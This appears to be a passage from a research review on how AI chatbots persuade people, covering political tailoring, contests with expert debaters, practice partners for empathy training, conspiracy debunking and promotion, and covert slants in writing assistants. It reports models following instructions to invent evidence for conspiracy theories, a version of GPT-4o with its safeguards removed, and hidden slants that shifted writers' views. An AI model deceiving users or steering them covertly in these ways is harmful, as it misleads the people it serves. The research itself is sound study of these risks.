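Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring in live debates, in which participants faced either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, GPT-4 received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation, and with these details it was more persuasive than human opponents. This result reflects AI and personal data combined, so the comparison with people doesn't by itself show how much the data contributed.

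*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of tailored and generic messages. GPT-4 argued against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to the characteristics and beliefs they had described at the start of the survey. The rest of those who received an argument had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, and tailoring had no clear advantage.

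Hackenburg and colleagues gave models richer information about each participant: their initial rating and written reasons and, in later experiments, also their age, gender, education, party, ideology and other details. In some conditions, models had been trained on conversations that included such information, or the reward model used it to choose replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. No version added more than one point.

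These results conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would have missed an advantage of 0.43 points. In one part of the British study, the margin of error on the effect of personalisation was about 0.4 points either way, even with more than 25,000 conversations. A profile probably helps a little. An operator who already has the data might well use it, since adding it takes almost no effort, but better instructions or training would bring a larger gain.

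### A profile and a reply

A chatbot can tailor a message using a profile it had before the conversation, but it needs no profile to tailor a reply to what the user just said. If someone objects that a higher minimum wage would close her brother's café, any competent chatbot will talk about small businesses, even if it has no other information about her.

In the British study, models without personal information still responded to everything the participant typed. The gain of 0.43 points therefore measures the benefit of having personal information in advance, not the benefit of responding to the person. Some participants probably told the chatbot in their first message what their profile would have contained.

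Responding to a person may add much more than having a profile of them. The team compared conversations with a 200-word message by the same model. Conversation added 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5, several times the gain from a profile. But the conversations were also longer and had room for more facts. To isolate the effect of responding, researchers would have to compare a conversation with an equally long text that contained as many facts but was written for somebody else.

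Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for conversation, but their chats lasted a few minutes at most and used an older model. The least effective method was often motivational interviewing, in which GPT-4 mainly responded to what people told it and offered no new information or arguments. This suggests that responsiveness alone does little to persuade people.

Chen and colleagues analysed 4,790 conversations and separated two kinds of tailoring: asking about the user's situation or priorities, and responding directly to the user's earlier claims. Both were associated with larger changes of opinion. However, a chatbot can do both more easily when the person is already open to its argument. The same problem affects their strongest result, that opinions moved furthest in chats where the model suggested practical actions such as contacting a politician. A chatbot has more occasion to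 suggest actions to someone who is coming round than to someone whose objections it has to rebut.

### Voters in three countries

Persuading people about a presidential candidate is harder than persuading them about an unfamiliar policy, because most voters have already made up their minds. In a study published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on candidates in three countries. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The researchers instructed the model to stay respectful and factual and to tailor its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. Every participant received tailored arguments, so the experiment can't show whether tailoring helped.

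The chats moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is more than political advertisements typically achieve. Discussing policies worked better than discussing personality. The effect was more than 10 points in Massachusetts, where the chatbot argued about a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Chatbots could also win support for candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects did not depend on hiding its purpose (Nature Asia, 2025).

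About a third of the effect in the American study remained a month later, compared with 36 to 42% for GPT-4o in the British study. One conversation can therefore have a lasting influence, although most of the immediate change disappears.

The chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than they moved existing supporters. Supporters had less room to move, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar imbalance in people's confidence in their political views. In its experiment with 1,968 people, personalised conversations with GPT-4 could weaken that confidence for up to 21 days but did not strengthen it.

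Small movements on a scale may not change any votes. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee of an early version of the article objected that a shift from 100 to 98 is not very meaningful, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. The effect on an election would depend on how many people cross it, and on how many voters would agree to such a conversation outside a paid study.

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those made for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate across countries and models. Vargiu and Nai see this as a sign of imbalances in the models' knowledge. The models may have learned from text that contains more false claims for one side, or more well-documented arguments for the other. The sources used for checking could also be slanted. Whatever the cause, two voters could ask the same model to make the case for opposing candidates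 and receive answers of unequal quality. It is unclear whether the errors affected how persuasive the chatbots were. One referee noted that accuracy did not correlate with persuasive success in the early version of the article, but suggested deliberately varying accuracy to test its effect.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

In Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points, while a political video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. These figures are larger than those in the British study partly because they measure the share of people who support the policy, so someone who moves from neutral to slight agreement counts fully as a new supporter.

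A technical fault left the minimum wage video blank, so the researchers used results from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the participants. From these, they estimated an effect of 6 points for the video and 14 for the chatbots.

The chatbots had more time to make their case. In a typical conversation they wrote more than 600 words, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute video. A campaign choosing between the two would also have to consider that voters can watch an advertisement passively but have to take part in a conversation. A short video is also not the strongest human competitor, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports tests against champion debaters.

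Among the newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 19 points, followed by GPT-5 at 16, Gemini 3 at 15 and Grok 4 at 12. The gap between Claude and Grok is fairly clear on the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise. The differences between Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini could be due to chance. The ranking is also based on only two issues and may not hold for others.

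All the models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one. The researchers could not tell whether the models or the audience caused this, because they had assigned each chatbot to argue against the participant's existing view. Liberal and conservative arguments therefore reached different people.

The companies' safeguards rarely stopped the models from trying to persuade people. In the first of the two experiments, every model did so in every conversation, as instructed. In the second, Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead.

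## Expert persuaders who lost to an AI and then practised with it

Kobi Hackenburg, who led the study of 19 models, later tested AI models against skilled human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive than every group. His team then gave the debaters a tool for practising with the AI that had beaten them. This is a rare case of one technology both persuading people and training them. The debaters changed how they argued after practising, but they still lost to the AI.

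### The human opponents

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. The first three followed the design of the 19-model study, with the same 100-point scale and a control group that chatted about a non-political topic. Each persuader argued by text for one of ten positions on British policy, typically for about 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

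The first experiment had three groups of human persuaders: a random group of online workers, the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, and the other groups had to use the same ones. The third experiment added professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

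The experts had a financial incentive to be persuasive. The most persuasive person in each expert group won £1,000, with smaller prizes for the next three. For each conversation, debaters and tournament winners also earned £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
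|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to rely on information. Of the people who started out opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and no one's estimate beat the AI's average. These estimates are rough because even the debaters had only about 18 conversations each.

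When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, which measured donations, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a chat of about ten minutes, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

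The revised abstract describes the AI as "more than 3x more effective". This ratio compares the increases over the control group, not the total sums raised. It is much less certain than the AI's lead of 14.7 pence, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the lead stays at 14.7 pence, the AI's effect could be anywhere from a little over twice to almost eleven times the canvassers' effect.

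Canvassers usually talk to people rather than type, so the text format probably put them at a disadvantage. The stakes were also low. By the time participants received another £1, about four and a half months later, neither kind of chat had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

### What the coaching tool changed

Forty-three of the debaters returned for the second experiment and spent two four-hour sessions with the coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and review their own conversations, each marked with how far it had moved the other person's opinion. At any point in those conversations, such as after an objection about cost, the tool could show what the AI would have written in their place.

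The debaters then returned to the same issues with new participants. The coaching had clearly changed how they wrote. Their messages were 19% longer than before, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, up from about three to between four and five. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them any more persuasive.

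Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The lead of 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that combines the AI's results across three experiments.) The debaters' gain of 1.0 point accounts for only about half of this change, and the rest seems to come from the AI performing slightly worse. No debaters returned without coaching for comparison, so even the debaters' gain could have come from greater familiarity with the task.

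### An AI held to human speed

The second experiment also tested an AI restricted to replies of about the same length and speed as a debater's. Without restrictions, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The restricted AI averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. It did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval of about 1.7 points either way.

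The AI's lead therefore depended on writing much more, much faster. Better phrasing or a better choice of argument should have preserved some of that lead in short messages. The researchers cut length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, but participants' ratings suggest that the amount of content did. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned from it, by about 12 points each, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only six or seven.

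The researchers attribute the advantage to information density, as in the earlier study. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, but the coached debaters matched the restricted AI with fewer than five. Each of their claims must have persuaded people more, or they must have persuaded people in ways that counting claims doesn't measure.

An older contest also suggests that persuasion takes more than facts. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, an essay by a competitive debater, describes a live debate between IBM's Project Debater and the debater Harish Natarajan. Natarajan won over more of the audience, although 58% found the AI's content more enriching, compared with 20% who preferred his. The essayist thinks Natarajan gave fewer facts but framed them more convincingly.

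Coaching can teach people to use more evidence, but the coached debaters still made far fewer claims than the AI, partly because no one can type 294 words in a second. The experiment also added to the gap, because its platform blocked pasting and didn't let people type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better, as might people who argue in speech, where an AI can't deliver 300 words at once.

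Copying the AI's style without checking the facts would be risky. In these experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, whereas in the final experiment of the 19-model study, inaccurate claims had added almost nothing to persuasion. When more of their partner's claims were false, participants were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had made things up. The coaching tool showed debaters how far each conversation had moved someone's opinion, and a debater who learns only from that number has little reason to be accurate.

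### Whether rehearsed skills carry over to people

The debaters had to apply what they had learned to real people. Many studies of AI rehearsal instead test the skill on another AI, and their results look much better.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, had 968 Americans comfort a chatbot that played someone with a painful problem, such as a lost job or a dying parent. Each participant had three four-minute text chats. Participants scored higher for things such as encouraging the other person to say more, and lower for things such as giving unwanted advice. Some received advice from an AI coach after each of the first two chats, which raised their scores by 0.98 standard deviations. Two short videos by a human expert raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations.

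GPT-4o played the person in distress, coached the participants and scored them, using the same criteria for coaching and scoring. Participants may therefore have learned, in part, what GPT-4o scores highly. To check this, Kumar and colleagues showed pairs of conversations to 150 people, who tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The researchers write that an observer would choose the conversation held after coaching about two-thirds of the time, but their own statistical model implies about 58% for a gain the size of the one from coaching. The observers only read the conversations, so the study doesn't show whether a friend in distress would have felt better.

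Participants overestimated their own skill. They said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much" after 87% of the chats, but the scoring model rated them as doing so effectively in only 9%.

In *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured the skill in conversations with people. Fifty-one health-care students and clinicians held a video call with an actor playing a patient with advanced cancer. About half then spent 30 minutes with SOPHIE, an animated AI patient that gave feedback, while the others read about the same skills. Everyone then spoke to an actor again. The actors and four other raters scored the calls without knowing who had trained with the AI.

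On a scale from 0 to 1, the SOPHIE group improved from 0.52 to 0.67 and the reading group from 0.59 to 0.65. The extra improvement was statistically significant, but the SOPHIE group had started lower and finished only 0.02 ahead. On empathy, both groups finished at 0.65. If the SOPHIE group's low first scores were partly due to chance, they would have risen somewhat without any training. The trial is therefore encouraging but weaker evidence than the headline result suggests. It also measured the skill on the same day and with actors, who know that nobody is dying, although they are more like patients than a chatbot is.

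Reading is also a weak baseline. Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation*, compared an AI patient with human actors. Medical students felt that both had improved their communication, but the actors scored higher. These were self-ratings, however, and the comforting experiment shows how unreliable such ratings can be.

### How a simulated partner can teach the wrong habit

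People learn from how a partner reacts, so a partner that reacts unrealistically can mislead them. In the clearest example, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025), 94 novice counsellors chatted with one AI patient, practised with a second for 20 minutes, and then chatted with a third. A random half also received AI feedback on each message they sent during practice, with a suggested alternative if the message could be better.

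The share of messages that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among counsellors who practised without feedback and rose by 5.4 points among those who practised with it. The rise could be due to chance, but the 15-point difference between the groups is unlikely to be. Both groups made fewer inappropriate suggestions.

Louie and colleagues trace this pattern to the simulated patients, which had instructions to resist advice. Counsellors saw their suggestions fail and made fewer. But the patients responded the same way whether or not a message showed empathy, so counsellors had no reason to keep showing it. Counsellors may also have shown less empathy at the end because the last patient was less forthcoming, but both groups met that patient, so this can't explain the difference between them.

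The counsellors without feedback didn't notice their empathy declining, and they became more confident in their listening skills. A trainee could leave such a course feeling ready for real clients after learning to treat them more coldly. Nobody tested the counsellors with real clients, so it's unclear whether they would have stayed colder with someone who reacted to kindness.

The AI patient's resistance was sometimes unrealistic. One participant said that it seemed stuck in a loop of politely refusing every suggestion, whereas most real people would eventually agree that a suggestion was a good idea just to end the discussion. Counsellors who practise only with stubborn patients don't learn to recognise that kind of empty agreement.

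A practice partner can also be too agreeable. Cross, Santos and colleagues (2026), who built a platform for rehearsing difficult conversations, warn that a compliant or sycophantic chatbot removes the tension that people need to practise handling. If someone rehearses a complaint to her boss with a chatbot that apologises at once, she may be unprepared when her boss gets angry.

Something similar may have happened in a trial at a British medical school, reported in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave 22 of 50 students access to an AI patient for three months on top of their usual teaching. These students improved by four or five points more than the others in a practical exam marked by trained examiners, but the interval for that difference runs from about −14 to 22 points, so the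 trial could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. The researchers suspect the AI patient made success too easy, because it lacked the emotional complexity and unpredictability of real patients.

Feedback can correct some of these habits but also create new ones. In the counselling experiment, the AI kept recommending empathy to a participant who had experience treating addiction. The patient was a father with a history of substance abuse who wanted more contact with his children. The participant said the concern should shift to the family and that they would be calling child protection services.

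## Conversations that reduce false beliefs and conversations that spread them

Most of the persuasion experiments described so far concerned policies on which informed people disagree, so a change of mind was neither right nor wrong. But a belief that the government staged the moon landings is false. Researchers have used conspiracy theories to test whether a chatbot can talk people out of false beliefs, and later whether the same kind of conversation can talk people into them. Chatbots can do both, and in the most direct comparison the average effects were about the same size.

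### Answering one person's evidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they felt supported it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Over three rounds of conversation, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, answered that evidence, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. Participants then rated their belief again. In the first of the two studies, they also did so ten days and two months later.

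The chatbot personalised its replies by answering each participant's own reasons. Suppose someone believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. A general article about the attacks might not mention this argument, but the chatbot can reply that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, so the towers could collapse without the steel melting.

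The conversations reduced belief by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 would end at about 64 and still lean towards the theory. The effect lasted at least two months, whereas most of the effect in the political experiments had gone after a month. The conversations also worked on people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and reduced belief in other conspiracy theories that weren't discussed.

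Of the claims the team submitted, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The 99.2% is far better than the 81% in the study of 19 models, where software did the rating.

The article later needed correcting. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied their screening rules as described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They corrected the archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in September 2026, and it now has 2,094 participants instead of 2,190. The reduction is still about 20% and still present at two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his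 students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The evidence is therefore strong for the immediate effect but thinner for its persistence, because only the first study had follow-ups, and its corrected sample is 748 people.

### Why the conversations work

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, studied 955 people and found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human. So the effect doesn't depend on people trusting a chatbot because they think machines are impartial.

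Facts seem to matter more. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand removed features of the original conversation one at a time and found that the effect depended on facts and evidence. Halving the length of the replies did not detectably weaken it. The limits that eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters were much stricter.

Tailoring arguments to a person's values seems to add little. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One chatbot tailored its information to the claim each person had made, and another also appealed to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, with no significant difference between them.

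The method has also worked on beliefs tied to prejudice and beliefs about very recent events. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports a trial that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,224 people. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) covers theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The researchers ran their experiment within days of the shooting, when there was much less settled evidence to cite.

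### The same conversation in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four studies each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In every study except the third, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

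In the first study, the team removed GPT-4o's safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o produced similar results in the second study, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

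| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

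One participant half believed that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, and the rating rose to 99. In a second conversation, GPT-4o explained what aircraft trails are, and the rating fell to 10.

Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting false claims received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false information, and had to confirm that they understood. A new chatbot, given the full transcript and the original instructions, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first study, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

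A correction can therefore undo the damage, at least under ideal conditions. In the experiment, it came within minutes, from a source with access to exactly what the first chatbot had said. Someone misled outside an experiment probably gets no such correction. The written notice may also explain much of the correction's effect, since people who learn that a source has lied tend to discount everything it told them. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone, nobody knows whether the false beliefs would have lasted two months, as the effect of debunking did.

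The participants were undecided, so these results don't show that a chatbot could win over a firm sceptic.

### A quiz with money at stake

People risk nothing by changing a rating on a scale. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) instead measured whether people would act on what a chatbot told them when a wrong answer could cost them money. They recruited 1,242 Americans, some to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and others to act as persuaders. The most accurate quiz takers won £10, twice the basic payment.

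Some people took the quiz alone, while the rest chatted about each question with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. The most persuasive human partners could win £10.

Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired a true answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh", a made-up people, had no written language. Others asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. For these, nobody knew the answer, and the partners received only recent data.

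Claude persuaded quiz takers to choose the answer it was promoting more often than the human persuaders did, whether that answer was right or wrong. Its persuasion raised their scores and earnings when the answer was right and lowered both when it was wrong.

Each quiz taker got both honest and dishonest help from the same partner, sometimes on consecutive questions. They had a reason to tell the two apart and knew the partner might not be helpful. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that warnings can reduce persuasion by 48%, but a general caution did not stop these quiz takers from losing money. They couldn't look anything up, and they didn't learn the correct answers until the end. The quiz therefore measures how well people can judge an argument without checking it. Many people also use chatbots this way when they are in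 a hurry.

### What feeling convinced tells the user

Being convinced by an argument is normally some evidence that it is sound. People are not especially gullible, and they respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. If true conclusions usually have stronger arguments, people should be convinced of true things more often than false ones.

How much a feeling of conviction should count depends on how often each kind of chatbot produces it. Suppose a user doesn't know whether a chatbot is honest. By Bayes' rule,

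odds of honesty afterwards = odds of honesty before × (chance an honest chatbot convinces / chance a dishonest one convinces)

If honest and dishonest chatbots are equally likely to convince her, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. She has learned that the chatbot argues well, but not whether it is right. Judging by average changes in belief, people who talked to GPT-4o when it was allowed to lie were roughly in this position.

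Very large changes of mind may be more informative. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. If the debunking chatbot is treated as the honest one, and half of all chatbots are honest, a user who has moved that far can put the chance that hers is honest at 16/(16 + 7), or about 70%. If only one chatbot in ten is honest, the chance is about 20%. She would learn much more from knowing who runs the chatbot and what they want than from how convinced she feels.

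Even this small advantage may have little to do with truth. In these studies the honest side nearly always argued that something had not happened. An automated check classed 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true. People may find it easier to drop a strange idea than to become certain of it, whether or not it is true. To test whether truth itself makes a difference, researchers would need chatbots that argue for real conspiracies, such as Watergate, to people who had never heard of them.

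People's other impressions were also a poor guide to which chatbot was misleading. In the first study, people rated the arguments for a conspiracy theory at 4.11 out of 5 on average and the arguments against at 3.84. They said the chatbot promoting the theory gave them more new information and was more collaborative than the one debunking it, and they rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. One likely reason is that everyone had chosen a theory they found partly plausible, so the promoting chatbot agreed with them and the debunking one had to contradict them.

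The rise in trust is worrying because, across the four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. Someone a chatbot has misled once might be easier to mislead again, though nobody has tested this.

### Whether truth has an advantage

One reason to expect true claims to be more persuasive is that they have more good evidence behind them. A chatbot arguing that the moon landings were real can cite the rocks that astronauts brought back, while one arguing that they were faked has to rely on things like odd shadows in photographs. But a speaker who is free to invent evidence can always produce more, so this advantage should appear only when the speaker has to be accurate.

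The third study by Costello and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, while the effect of promotion fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

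Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to these failures to comply, but by their own figures, weaker arguments mattered at least as much. The overall average rise of 4.6 points implies a rise of nearly 8 in the conversations where the model did argue for the theory. By that estimate, weaker arguments account for about four of the seven lost points and failures to comply for about three. The comparison is rough because the team recruited the two groups separately, and the people in the third study were about eleven years younger on average.

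Comparing promotion with debunking within the third study avoids that problem. When the researchers excluded conversations in which the model would not have promoted the theory, debunking was ahead by 3.1 points (confidence interval from just above zero to 6.1). Truth therefore seems to have some advantage when both sides must stick to accurate claims, but that advantage may be small.

The chatbot raised belief by nearly 8 points using mostly accurate claims, apparently by presenting information selectively. Even in the quarter of conversations promoting the belief that had the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 points in the third study and by about 11 in each of the first two.

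False claims added surprisingly little persuasive power, at least among the newer models in the table. Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most, while Gemini 3 Pro made the largest share and raised belief the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, though the study of 19 models suggested a similar one.

GPT-5.2, the fourth model in that study, shows that a developer can build in a preference for accuracy. It had the same instructions to promote the theory as the other models but tried to in only 21% of conversations. In most of the rest it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The other three models followed the instructions in 88 to 97% of conversations, so users' protection against an operator who wanted to mislead them depended heavily on which company's chatbot they used.

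The other reason to expect true beliefs to prevail is that they hold up when checked. In the fourth study, people in both the promotion and debunking groups had the corrective conversation, which reversed the effect of promotion but left the effect of debunking in place. This is the best evidence for a truth advantage in these experiments, but the advantage depends on an accurate checker and on someone starting the check. Few learners caught the errors planted in the statistics tutor.

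Debunking outperformed promotion most clearly in its effect on what people were willing to share. Participants in the fourth study wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After promotion, the proportion who would post in favour rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and did not detectably change with Gemini.

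Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing what might be false, because doing so could damage their reputation. That would slow the spread of false beliefs. It may be less help to a person who already holds one, since nobody will correct a belief she never mentions.

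## Covert steering in writing assistants and in eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use

People in the conspiracy-theory experiments could see what the conversation was about, but covert steering can also happen while someone is busy with another task, such as writing a post or planning a budget. Researchers first studied this in writing assistants, which suggest words as a person types, and found clear effects on opinions. Another team hid an argument in a general chatbot that people used for eight weeks, and users' opinions hardly changed. A side experiment on the same platform may partly explain this, because a hidden slant had a much larger effect when the researchers asked people to discuss the topic.

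### A writing assistant with an opinion

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that showed a suggestion in grey whenever they paused. They could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for half of these people and criticise it for the other half.

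Five hundred other people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Using the assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence matched its slant. People who wrote without the assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences. Doubling the odds would raise that to about 44%.

Some participants probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the effect was largest among those who took less than 160 seconds. But the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

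Participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations the other way. Because the two assistants shifted opinions in opposite directions, their slant must have caused the difference, not the mere presence of suggestions.

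Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with it, 10% thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who disagreed, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. The division into these two groups is approximate, because the researchers asked people about their initial views only at the end, and the assistant had also slightly affected those answers.

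### Replications with newer models and other topics

Sterling Williams-Ceci later led two more experiments by the same group, with 2,582 people in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and AI suggestions in favour of the tests moved their opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale.

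Another group in that experiment read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without suggestions. Their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain the effect. However, a list is easier to skim than a suggestion that appears where people are looking, so the extra effect may come as much from closer attention to the arguments as from writing with an AI.

The second experiment fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study by measuring people's opinions weeks before they wrote. It covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw slanted suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while people who wrote alone did not.

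About 30% of those who used the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, but their opinions still shifted. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, comparing them with the control group isn't a fair randomised test. But the comparison probably understates the effect. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who refused everything probably started further from its position.

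People were no more aware of the bias than before. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that telling people about the bias didn't help either. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether the shift lasted.

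A model's slant doesn't always carry over into what people write. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) calls the earlier findings mixed and cites a study by Baumler and Daumé in which stories stayed stereotyped even though the model suggested words that went against the stereotype. Those suggestions were single words, which a writer can easily fit into the story already in mind, whereas a whole sentence is more likely to introduce a new argument.

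### Choosing among ideas the assistant supplied

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the psychological mechanism, and listed three possibilities. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, infer their opinion from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall.

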